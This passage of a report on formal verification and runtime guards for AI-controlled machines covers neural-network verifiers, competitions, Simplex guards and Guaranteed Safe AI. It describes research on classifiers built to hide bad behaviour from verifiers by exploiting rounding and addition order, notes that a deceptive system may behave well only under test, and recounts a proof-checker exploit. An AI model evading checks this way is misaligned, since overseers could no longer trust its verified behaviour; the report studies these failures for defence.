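Their program, Reluplex, looks for an input that breaks a rule. It treats the network as a set of constraints and repairs the broken ones one at a time. The equations of their worked example describe the two-neuron network above. The question is whether *y* can be 0.5 or more when *x* is between 0 and 1:

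1. All values start at 0. The output *y* is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The outputs of the two ReLUs must now add up to 0.5, so Reluplex raises the first one to 0.5.
3. A ReLU can't output 0.5 when its input is 0, so Reluplex raises that input to 0.5.
4. The first ReLU's input is *x*, so *x* becomes 0.5. The second ReLU's input becomes −0.5, and its output correctly stays at 0.

Every constraint now holds, so the answer is yes, and Reluplex found it without splitting a unit. In the aircraft tests, it split a unit only after repairing it five times. If every branch ends in a contradiction, that proves no input breaks the rule.

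| Rule | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
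| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | False | 11 hours |
| Three other checks for consistent advice | 1 each | Proved | 50, 28 and 5.5 hours |

Katz and colleagues judged the 35 counterexamples to the second rule acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may keep recommending a turn when the intruder is far away. The specification therefore needed correcting, rather than the networks. The counterexample to the "weak left" rule exposed a real fault, because the network gave different advice from the table it was supposed to replace. Simulations had already suggested this, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

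Reluplex examined a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible cases. For the first rule, it made about 1.5 million splits across 41 networks. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough for the bounds to determine the rest.

General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. Katz and colleagues tested five of them on eight simpler questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per question. The best one solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

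These networks are now an easy test. The 2025 competition checked the first four rules on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, making 186 cases, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. Three programs settled all 186, including the five that Reluplex had left unfinished, and found 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours per proof of the first rule. Faster computers account for part of the improvement, but one of the three programs, nnenum, didn't use a GPU.

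### Parameters, inputs and the breadth of the rule

The overall winner in 2025 was α,β-CROWN, a program developed by a team led from the University of Illinois. Its results show how poorly the number of parameters predicts whether a proof will succeed:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | What each rule covers | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Every state of the controlled system | 12 of 12 |
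| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | A broad range of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | The whole input range | 32 of 32 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Slight changes to one image | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Slight changes to one image | 129 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to between one pixel and the whole of one image | 18 of 18 |

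The percentages for the transformers and the CIFAR-100 classifiers make these networks look harder to verify than they are, because the test designers removed images that a basic method could handle. The lattice networks are unusually easy to verify for their size, because their special structure makes many weights zero and they have two inputs, so a program can cut the input range into small squares.

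VGGNet-16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. But if only one pixel can change, most of its units receive almost the same input whatever value the pixel takes, and a unit whose input stays positive throughout never needs to be split into cases. The ACAS Xu rules cover wide ranges of distance, angle and speed, so many more units have inputs that can be either positive or negative. Proofs of the aircraft rules are also more useful, because a proof that changing one pixel can't alter the classification of a particular photograph doesn't apply to any other photograph.

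Katz and colleagues measured how the width of the input range affected proof time for a single ACAS Xu network. They checked whether the advice for a chosen input stayed the same when all five quantities could shift by a small amount. The proof took 6 seconds for a shift of 0.01, 22 minutes for 0.05 and 4 hours for 0.1, so a range ten times as wide took about 2,400 times as long. Disproving a rule can be faster than proving one. Around another input, Reluplex took 10 minutes to prove the rule for a shift of 0.025, but only 24 seconds to find a counterexample for 0.05.

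Two networks that behave identically can differ in how hard they are to verify. For a set of tests called Relusplitter, researchers rewrote existing networks so that they gave the same outputs but had more units that switch between positive and negative. α,β-CROWN settled 171 of the set's 220 cases, and the next-best verifier settled 77.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger contest, with 13 programs and 3,618 cases. α,β-CROWN won again. The organisers also introduced a new format that can express nonlinear rules and rules about more than one run of a network.

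Both additions would help the warehouse team. Their network has 3 inputs, 128 inner units and about 4,500 weights, so it is smaller than an ACAS Xu network in every respect. If its units are ReLUs, current programs could probably determine within minutes whether it obeys its braking rule. But stopping distance depends on the square of the speed, which the old format couldn't express. The engineers would have had to divide the speed range into slices and apply the longest stopping distance in each slice to the whole slice. A heavily loaded robot moving at 1.9 to 2 metres per second would have to brake within 2.2 metres, although a robot at 1.9 needs only 2.0. A good network might fail this stricter rule, and the engineers would then need thinner slices.

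With the new format, they could also require that if the robot brakes for an obstacle at one distance, it brakes at any shorter distance, given the same speed and load. Checking this means comparing two runs of the network.

A camera network is harder to verify because it has more inputs and because the engineers can't specify every picture that shows a person, just as they can't specify every picture that shows a runway. They can check whether small changes to a given picture affect the output. Dennis and colleagues avoided the specification problem by proving only what their agent does with its beliefs.

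### Controllers in a feedback loop

The ACAS Xu proofs concern single pieces of advice. They don't show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. To prove that, a program has to account for how each action changes the next input.

Suppose the robot starts between 5 and 5.1 metres from a rack. The program calculates every command the network might give in that range, then every position and speed the robot might have a tenth of a second later. It then repeats the process from this new range. Each calculated range has to be slightly too large to include every real possibility, and the next step starts from that enlarged range. After enough steps, the range may grow to include collisions that could never happen.

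A separate competition tests programs on such loops. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the results of four programs on 12 tasks, including these:

| Task | Controller | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a car that suddenly slows down | 5 layers of 20 units | 5 seconds | All four programs proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
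| Bring a drone with four rotors to a set height | 3 layers of 64 units | 5 seconds | Proved by CORA in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Balance a pole in the middle of a cart's track | Acts 50 times a second | 10 seconds | Proved only by CORA, for a smaller range of starting states, in 227 seconds |
| Dock a spacecraft within a speed limit | 2 layers of 256 units | 40 seconds | Nobody proved it |

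One of the four programs, immrax, solved a different version of the car task, in which the network reacts continuously instead of ten times a second.

These controllers are much smaller than the largest networks in the other competition. None has more than 1,000 units, 5 hidden layers or 12 inputs. Even so, a third program, JuliaReach, could verify the drone task only after shrinking each range of starting values to a hundredth of its size. For the pole, CORA cut each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its length, which leaves less than 3% of the original starting states. The pole's controller acts 500 times in 10 seconds, so small overestimates can build up. Bastani and colleagues verified their cart-pole tree in 1.5 seconds, but only for ten steps in simplified physics.

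The spacecraft appears safe in simulations, but there is no proof that it is. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its speed limit, which rises nonlinearly with distance from the target. The verification programs solved essentially the same cases in 2026 as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

Changing how a network is trained can help verification more than shrinking the network. For a task in which a robot must steer around an obstacle, the organisers supplied two controllers of the same size, one trained in the ordinary way and the other trained on whole ranges of states at once to make it less sensitive to small uncertainties in its input. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the other. JuliaReach could verify only the second.

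Another task shows why the loop matters for aircraft. It uses a system related to ACAS Xu that advises a pilot to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft is about 130 feet above an intruder and descending towards it, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. The advice allows the pilot some choice in how hard to accelerate.

| Initial descent, feet per second | Pilot always accelerates moderately | Pilot always makes the worst permitted choice |
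|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | False |
| 25.5 | False | False |
| 28.5 | False | False |

At 22.5 feet per second, the same network giving the same advice passes or fails depending on how the pilot responds, so a rule about the advice alone would not capture the difference.

### Proofs that fail in deployed arithmetic

Verification programs usually prove properties of an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers, but real computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so a computer that works out 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right gets 0. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1. A network adds up long lists of numbers, and the order can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once.

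Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that someone could exploit this to hide bad behaviour from a verifier. They built image classifiers that changed their answers depending on the precision or the order of the arithmetic. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at another. They then ran eight verifiers in ten set-ups. Every verifier missed both the classifier that reacted to precision and the hardest to detect of those that reacted to order. This last classifier never misbehaved in the eight environments they tried, but some orders of addition would have triggered the bad behaviour.

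Rounding can also affect ordinary networks if an output lies very close to the limit. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples in the 2025 competition that broke a rule on one machine but not on another. For 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the rule's conditions exactly and ran every counterexample in one fixed version of the reference software. If the output didn't violate the rule but came within 0.0001 of doing so, the verification program still got its points, but the organisers didn't use the counterexample to reject another program's proof. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise, since the reference software rounds too.

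Verifiers can also have bugs. One 2025 test set had 50 cases, each with a well-hidden counterexample, so every rule to be proved was false. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, wrongly reported proofs for 12 of them, and CORA for 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its own team had designed the tests.

Szász and colleagues suggested where to start on a verifier that avoids the rounding problem, though they did not build one. Engineers could fix the processor, the precision and the order of every addition, then have the verifier follow exactly the same steps and allow for rounding at each one. This is realistic for a controller on a dedicated aircraft computer, but much less so for a model that runs on whatever GPUs a data centre has free. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores values with a set number of decimal or binary places and makes rounding errors easier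 to bound.

A verifier could also allow for every possible order of addition. A textbook result says that when a computer adds *n* numbers, the error is at most about

(*n* − 1) × *u* × (the sum of the numbers without their signs),

whatever the order, where *u* is the relative rounding error of one operation, about 0.00000006 in the 32-bit format. For the three numbers above, this gives an error of up to 4. The exact answer is 1, so the verifier would have to assume a result anywhere from −3 to 5, which includes the troublesome 0. For 64 numbers of ordinary size, around 1 each, the allowance is only about 0.0002. The warehouse team could probably afford this in each layer of its network, while a network with suspiciously large weights would fail the check. The allowances add up over many layers, however, and looser bounds make some true rules impossible to prove.

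Bugs need a different remedy. Kaulen and colleagues propose, as a long-term goal, that verifiers output a full proof that a small independent program could check. Such a check would have caught false proofs like those of NeuralSAT and CORA, but it would miss a rounding problem if the proof still assumed exact arithmetic.

### AI-written proofs for ordinary code

A robot also contains a lot of ordinary software, which reads the sensors, converts the network's output into commands and keeps the log. The main limit on verifying this kind of code used to be specialist labour. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years.

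AI has greatly reduced the cost of formal verification. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported a project with its partner Theorem in which the Claude model wrote machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs that would have made the proof impossible.

The proofs cover particular security properties. Claude proved that certain test programs built from one library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The test programs do one thing at a time, so the proof doesn't cover errors that arise when several tasks share memory. It also doesn't show that the library calculates the right answers. If the warehouse team used such a library to read the load scale, a proof like this could rule out some crashes, but the team would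 still need a separate proof that the software converts the reading into kilograms correctly.

An ordinary program checks each step of these proofs, so people only have to decide whether Claude proved the statement they need. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work will be writing good specifications.

Programmers divide code into functions with separate purposes, so a proof can deal with them one at a time. A neural network's weights come with no such divisions, but researchers who work out how a network does its task can sometimes use that knowledge to shorten a proof.

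AI can also write the verifiers. Two people at Stony Brook University had Claude write the code for vibecheck over two months, and the program came second in the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues list nnenum, an older verifier from the same university, in eleventh place, though it entered fewer of the tests. But when vibecheck reports that a rule holds, an engineer has to trust that its code has no serious bugs. Until verifiers output proofs that a separate program can check, she would be wise to run a second, independently written verifier on the same rule.

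## Can a small verified guard make a large unverified system safe?

If a network is too large to verify, engineers can put a runtime guard between it and the machine it controls. The network proposes each command, and the guard replaces any command that could lead to harm. The safety proof then covers only the guard, the safe behaviour it falls back on and the physics of the machine. The network can be any size, and its developers can retrain it without repeating the proof.

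*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but can't prove the same of a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, remove or change items, and a small program then checks that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The user always gets a correctly sorted list and at worst waits longer.

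A command to a machine is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's solution is to reject any command that might put the machine in a state a simple controller can't recover from, and let all others through.

### The Simplex architecture

Sha's design for machines, the Simplex architecture, has three parts. The untrusted controller does the job well, but nobody has verified it. The safe controller is simple enough to verify and may do little more than stop the machine. A verified switching rule decides which of them is in charge. The system repeats these steps many times a second:

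1. Sensors measure the machine's state, such as its position and speed.
2. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
3. The switching rule works out which states the machine could be in by the next cycle if it carried out the command.
4. If the safe controller could still prevent harm from all of those states, the machine carries out the command.
5. Otherwise the safe controller takes over.

It isn't enough to check that nothing bad has happened yet. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no controller can save it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the safe controller, starting from there, can avoid harm and keep the machine in recoverable states from then on. The proof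 rests on the condition that the guard permits only such states:

- The machine starts in a recoverable state.
- A command from the untrusted controller goes through only if it leads to another recoverable state.
- If the safe controller takes over, it also keeps the machine in recoverable states.

The machine therefore stays in recoverable states however long it runs. None of these steps depends on how the untrusted controller works, so the argument holds even if malware has infected the controller, as *S3A* (2012) points out. But the malware must not be able to alter or slow the guard, so Sha asks engineers to verify the guard's separation from the controller too. *S3A* describes a version in which the guard runs on its own chip.

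The safe controller also needs somewhere safe to take the machine. A ground robot can stop. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that an aeroplane can circle and a spacecraft can move to a safe orbit.

### A guard that brakes

Suppose a delivery robot has a top speed of 10 metres per second, a learned controller, and a guard whose only safe action is to brake at 5 metres per second squared. The brakes start to work up to 0.2 seconds after the robot crosses the guard's line, including the wait for the next sensor reading. At top speed, the robot covers

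10 × 0.2 = 2 metres

before it begins to slow down, and

10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres

while braking. The guard must therefore act when the obstacle is at least 12 metres away.

If the distance sensor can be wrong by 1 metre, a reading of 12 metres may mean that the obstacle is only 11 metres away. The robot would then have 9 metres in which to brake and would hit the obstacle at about 3 metres per second. To prevent this, the guard must act at a reading of 13 metres. When the sensor errs in the other direction, the guard will act while the obstacle is still 14 metres away, 2 metres earlier than necessary.

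Other assumptions move the line too. Each row below changes one thing about the original example:

| Assumption | Reading at which the guard must act |
|---|---|
| Exact sensor, dry ground, obstacle stands still | 12 m |
| Distance may be wrong by 1 m | 13 m |
| Delay is 0.4 seconds | 14 m |
| A person walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s while it stops | 15.3 m |
| Wet ground halves the braking | 22 m |

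A guard set for dry ground would let the robot hit an obstacle at about 7 metres per second on wet ground. The proof would contain no error, but it would assume stronger braking than the robot has on wet ground. The engineers could assume wet ground at all times, but that would limit the robot to about 7 metres per second wherever it can see only 12 metres ahead.

### Shielding a system that learns by trial

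In reinforcement learning, a system may do dangerous things before it learns to avoid them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) puts a guard called a shield around the learner. A program builds the shield from a rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment.

Suppose the warehouse robot must never run out of power away from its charger. It moves along a corridor of numbered squares, with the charger at square 0. Each step uses one unit of charge, even if the robot stays where it is. The program starts with the forbidden states, in which the battery is empty and the robot is not at the charger. It then works backwards:

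1. With 1 unit left at square 2 or beyond, every action leads to a forbidden state, so the program removes these states as well.
2. With 2 units left at square 3 or beyond, every action leads to a state it has just removed, so it removes these too.
3. It continues until there is nothing more to remove.

In every remaining state, the robot's units of charge at least equal the number of its square. If the robot is at square 3 with 4 units and the learner selects a move to square 4, the robot would arrive with only 3 units, so the shield blocks the move. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how a shield substitutes an action that satisfies the rule, which here could be a step back towards the charger. The learner can choose freely again at the next step.

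In the 2017 experiments, shields made learning safe and, in most cases, improved it. A shielded learner doesn't waste attempts on actions that the rule forbids. But someone has to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states. If a worn battery sometimes loses two units per step, the robot in the example can stop halfway home even though the shield made no error.

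### Guards in aircraft and cars

In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot fainted in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The untrusted controller here was a person, but the guard works the same way. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began its recovery manoeuvre now, compares that path with a terrain map, and acts when the path plus a safety margin meets the ground.

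Airliners use a related design. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main controller and a second, simpler one based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The main controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the simpler one can handle. *S3A* also lists pacemakers and a fleet of remote-controlled cars among the uses of Simplex.

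For driving, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) in 2017. It turns principles of careful driving into formulas that a guard can check. The simplest gives the minimum gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

*vt* + *at*²/2 + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*c*)

Here *v* is the rear car's speed and *t* its reaction time. During that time it may be accelerating at *a*, and afterwards it brakes at *b* or harder. The front car's speed is *w*, and *c* is the hardest it might brake. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with *t* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *c* = 8, the gap must be 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres. The delivery robot's calculation didn't need the acceleration terms because the robot was already at top speed.

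Other RSS rules cover cutting in, right of way and places with a poor view. A car that follows them can still be in a crash, for example if someone runs into it from behind, but it should not cause one. The guarantee depends on numbers that somebody has to choose. Assuming that the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² increases the required gap to 45.4 metres, and other drivers are more likely to cut into a larger gap. RSS also can't correct errors in the camera's measurement of the gap.

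A guard for a self-driving car can also calculate the car's possible paths while the car is moving. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the guard calculates every position the car could reach in the near future and switches to a safe controller if any of them overlaps an obstacle or the possible positions of another vehicle.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a guard that checks the safe controller's planned commands during operation. The safe controller therefore doesn't have to be verified in advance, and it can be a neural network too. In a simulated case study with groups of F-16s, the guard provably prevented collisions between aircraft flown by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. This is good evidence for the method, but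 collisions in the simulation depend only on factors the modellers included.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares the main options for the switching rule. A rule that engineers work out in advance and that looks one cycle ahead takes very little computation, but it may be too restrictive if their description of the recoverable states is too narrow. A guard that searches for a proof during operation can be less restrictive, but it needs more computing power and may run out of time. If it does, some designs fall back on a stored plan that has already been checked.

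### When a guard intervenes too often

An overcautious guard can be dangerous because people switch it off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough to make pilots turn the system off. The developers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among the requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering.

To find out how late the guard could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers decided that a recovery counts as a nuisance if it starts 1.5 seconds or more before the last moment it could still clear the ground. Pilots can choose smaller safety margins for low flying. They can also turn the guard off, and having that option made them trust it more. The guard doesn't act during landing or refuelling.

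Even rare false alarms add up. If the delivery robot's guard checks the distance ten times a second for ten hours a day, it makes 360,000 checks a day. One false alarm per 100,000 checks would cause three or four unnecessary emergency stops a day.

A guard that hands control back as soon as the danger has passed may also switch on and off rapidly, which wears out the brakes and annoys passengers. Hobbs and colleagues describe two remedies. The guard can keep control until the machine meets a separate condition, as Auto GCAS does until the aircraft is on a clear path. Or it can choose the permitted command closest to the untrusted controller's command, so that the robot slows gently instead of braking at full force. The second remedy usually takes more computing power.

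### What the guard takes on trust

The braking guard needs to know how far away the obstacle is. Even if it uses its own laser scanner instead of relying on the camera network, the proof takes the scanner's reading as given. A faulty sensor can also make the guard itself dangerous. If the navigation system fails, Auto GCAS could roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so its developers added checks that prevent it from acting on suspect data.

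The guard also relies on a model of the machine and its surroundings. Luckcuck calls the difference between such a model and the real world the "reality gap". A crude model can still be useful. Luckcuck cites a comparison in which a simple simulation reproduced all but one of 33 bugs found when a robot was tested in the field. But those bugs were already known, and the comparison doesn't show how many hazards both the simulation and the field test missed.

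Finally, someone has to write down the guard's rule. Sha's example of a well-guarded device is a hospital pump that gives patients a painkiller when they press a button. Nobody can verify what the patient will do, but the pump must remain safe regardless. A limit on the dose is easy to state. A similar limit on quantity would have stopped the hospital's ordering agent from buying 400 vials instead of 40, but not from buying 40 vials of the wrong drug. A guard couldn't enforce a rule against "unwise orders" because the rule doesn't specify anything for the guard to calculate.

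For some machines, engineers can set the limit in hardware. If the delivery robot's motor can't drive it faster than 5 metres per second, the robot needs only 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 metres to stop on dry ground, whatever its software does.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this approach to AI in general. They want AI systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee, built from three components:

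- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The braking guard has simple versions of all three. Its world model is the formula for stopping distance, its specification is that the robot must not hit anything, and its verification is the argument about recoverable states. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest ranked traffic rules, models of other road users, and a backup system that follows a smaller set of rules when the car leaves familiar conditions. While the car drives, monitors would check whether the assumptions still hold.

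They argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for powerful AI, because testers may miss a failure and a deceptive system may behave well only while being tested. They compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

Engineers could write the world model by hand for simple machines, but they would need AI's help to model complex surroundings. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for learned models that a computer can analyse formally and whose error engineers can measure. A guard could then add that error to its margin, as with the extra metre for the distance sensor. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions are not enough to make a world model safe. For example, a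 model could predict thousands of ordinary journeys correctly but still be wrong about a rare patch of ice.

### Can anyone specify the world well enough?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an August 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson, argues that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. Engineers used formal verification on software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. The verification showed that certain bugs would not make the software fail, but it proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. Dickson accepts that models can give useful estimates, as they do for bridges, but objects to calling these guarantees.

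Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating the whole body, with its 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A reader objected that Dalrymple and colleagues had given a narrower example, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. This example is much more realistic, since the machine could compare each order with a list of known pathogens. But the list can't include a dangerous virus that nobody has discovered or designed yet.

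*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds, makes the related objection that someone who proves an AI safe according to a world model still has to convince others that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time studying the threats directly.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this criticism. They point out that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them openly. It can also include uncertainty. Instead of predicting what a pedestrian will do, for example, it can allow for every movement she might make. They even give a simple formula. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *e* at each step, a system that is proved safe for *n* steps is really safe with a probability of at least

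(1 − *e*)^*n*.

The formula shows how accurate the model has to be. The delivery robot's guard makes 360,000 checks a day. With a one-in-a-million chance of error at each check, the guarantee for a whole day is only 70%. To reach 99.9%, the chance of error must be below about 1 in 360 million. The robot may do much better in practice, because most errors in the model won't cause a collision. But that extra confidence comes from experience, not from the proof.

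Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out a complicated, dangerous plan must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a guard has to recognise every plan that would cause harm.

Steve Omohundro, who supports the proposal, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers can design new systems so that proof is possible, and don't have to verify arbitrary ones. Another commenter agreed that a program could carry a proof that it will never run two motors in opposite directions. But nobody knows how to specify that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database through a series of innocent-looking requests. Omohundro said the immediate aim was to protect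 infrastructure, such as software and cryptographic keys, against attacks by AI.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour faces fundamental limits as well as practical ones. Part of the argument is that some simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete. That alone is not decisive, since verifying a neural network is also NP-complete and programs often do it in practice. The difficulty of describing harm is more serious, because a faster computer wouldn't make it easier.

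The critics' case is strongest for harms that depend on how human bodies, minds or societies respond. It is weaker for a braking robot or an aircraft approaching the ground, where a few measurable quantities determine most of the danger and engineers can allow for errors in measuring each one. Even in those cases, the word "guarantee" is misleading unless the assumptions are stated with it.

### ARIA's change of course

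The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million behind a programme to test these ideas. The programme's original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed that advanced AI should help build "gatekeepers", which would let an AI agent act only within agreed limits. The programme aimed to show that a gatekeeper could work in at least one demanding field, such as balancing an electricity grid. In April 2025, the University of Oxford reported that nine teams would work on guarantees for safety-critical uses (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

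In November 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved £18 million to software tools for building models and checking proofs. It later cancelled the next round of funding for physical systems but let existing projects finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million and test whether AI can help prove properties of widely used software and hardware.

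In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Neither reason for the change is an admission that the physical world is too hard to specify. But the programme has moved to a field where the critics agree that proofs work best, because engineers can describe a computer program exactly. Ammann adds that people will still have to check the specifications and assumptions behind AI-written proofs.

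Physical systems remain a longer-term goal. Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller that engineers would certify together, much as in Simplex. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications before then.

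## How do the three properties trade off against each other?

The warehouse robot's decision tree is legible, traceable and verifiable, but many systems have only one or two of these properties.

### Having one property without another

Suppose engineers replace the robot's controller with a look-up table. The table has five inputs, each rounded to one of 20 levels, so it has 20⁵ = 3.2 million rows, each holding one command. A computer that checks a million rows a second can test every row against the braking rule in about three seconds, using the worst reading that rounds to that row. A person spending ten seconds on each row would need 1,111 eight-hour days. An investigator can find the row that led to a collision, but if a learning algorithm filled in the table, she can't tell from the row why the robot kept driving.

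Mathematics has a more extreme example. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. According to Superinteressante's *Matemático da Anthropic prova Hipótese de Riemann, maior problema da matemática* (2026), the proof runs to about 17 million lines in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Two independent groups confirmed it within a day. At ten seconds a line, one person would need more than 20 working years to read it.

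The reverse also happens. This program is easy to read, but nobody has proved that it always stops:

```
start with any whole number n above zero
while n is not 1:
    if n is even, halve it
    if n is odd, triple it and add 1
```

Starting from 6, the Collatz rule produces 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Collatz conjecture holds that every starting number eventually leads to 1. *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture* (Evans, 2026) quotes the mathematician Paul Erdős as saying that mathematics may not be ready for such problems. The conjecture was still open on 1 December 2026, when theHigherGeometer (2026) suggested it as perhaps the hardest open conjecture that is simple to explain.

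Limiting the inputs can make such a program verifiable. People have tested every starting number up to about 2.36 × 10²¹, which is more than the largest 64-bit number, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. If a robot's software ran this loop only on 64-bit starting numbers, engineers would know that it stops, provided the program could store the larger numbers it produces along the way.

In July 2026, Lean accepted a "disproof" of the conjecture. According to the postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar had produced it with help from AI, and it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks each step. The developers fixed the bug within an hour of the report. The release notes from Lean (2026) say that a malicious program could have used it to get any theorem accepted. A separate checker didn't have this bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could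 exploit a different bug in each checker. People who can't read a proof depend entirely on the checker, so they have a strong reason to keep it small and to use more than one.

A program can also be legible and verified without being traceable. Suppose the robot chooses at random whether to pass a pallet on the left or the right. Engineers can read that rule and prove both routes are safe. But if the robot doesn't record its random numbers, an investigator can't reconstruct why it went left on a particular day.

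The robot with a camera network and a belief-desire-intention agent leaves a trace of every decision, but a computer can verify only the agent.

### Explaining a decision and proving a rule

The properties are independent, but a simple structure often helps with more than one of them. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) makes this precise by analyzing how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a model's decisions.

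Take a robot with four yes-or-no inputs: whether a person is ahead, whether the load is heavy, whether the robot is fast and whether the floor is wet. It brakes if there is a person ahead, or if it is fast and its load is heavy. Now suppose it has braked with no person ahead, a heavy load, high speed and a dry floor. An investigator might ask:

- How many inputs would have to change for the robot to keep driving? One is enough, such as a lighter load.
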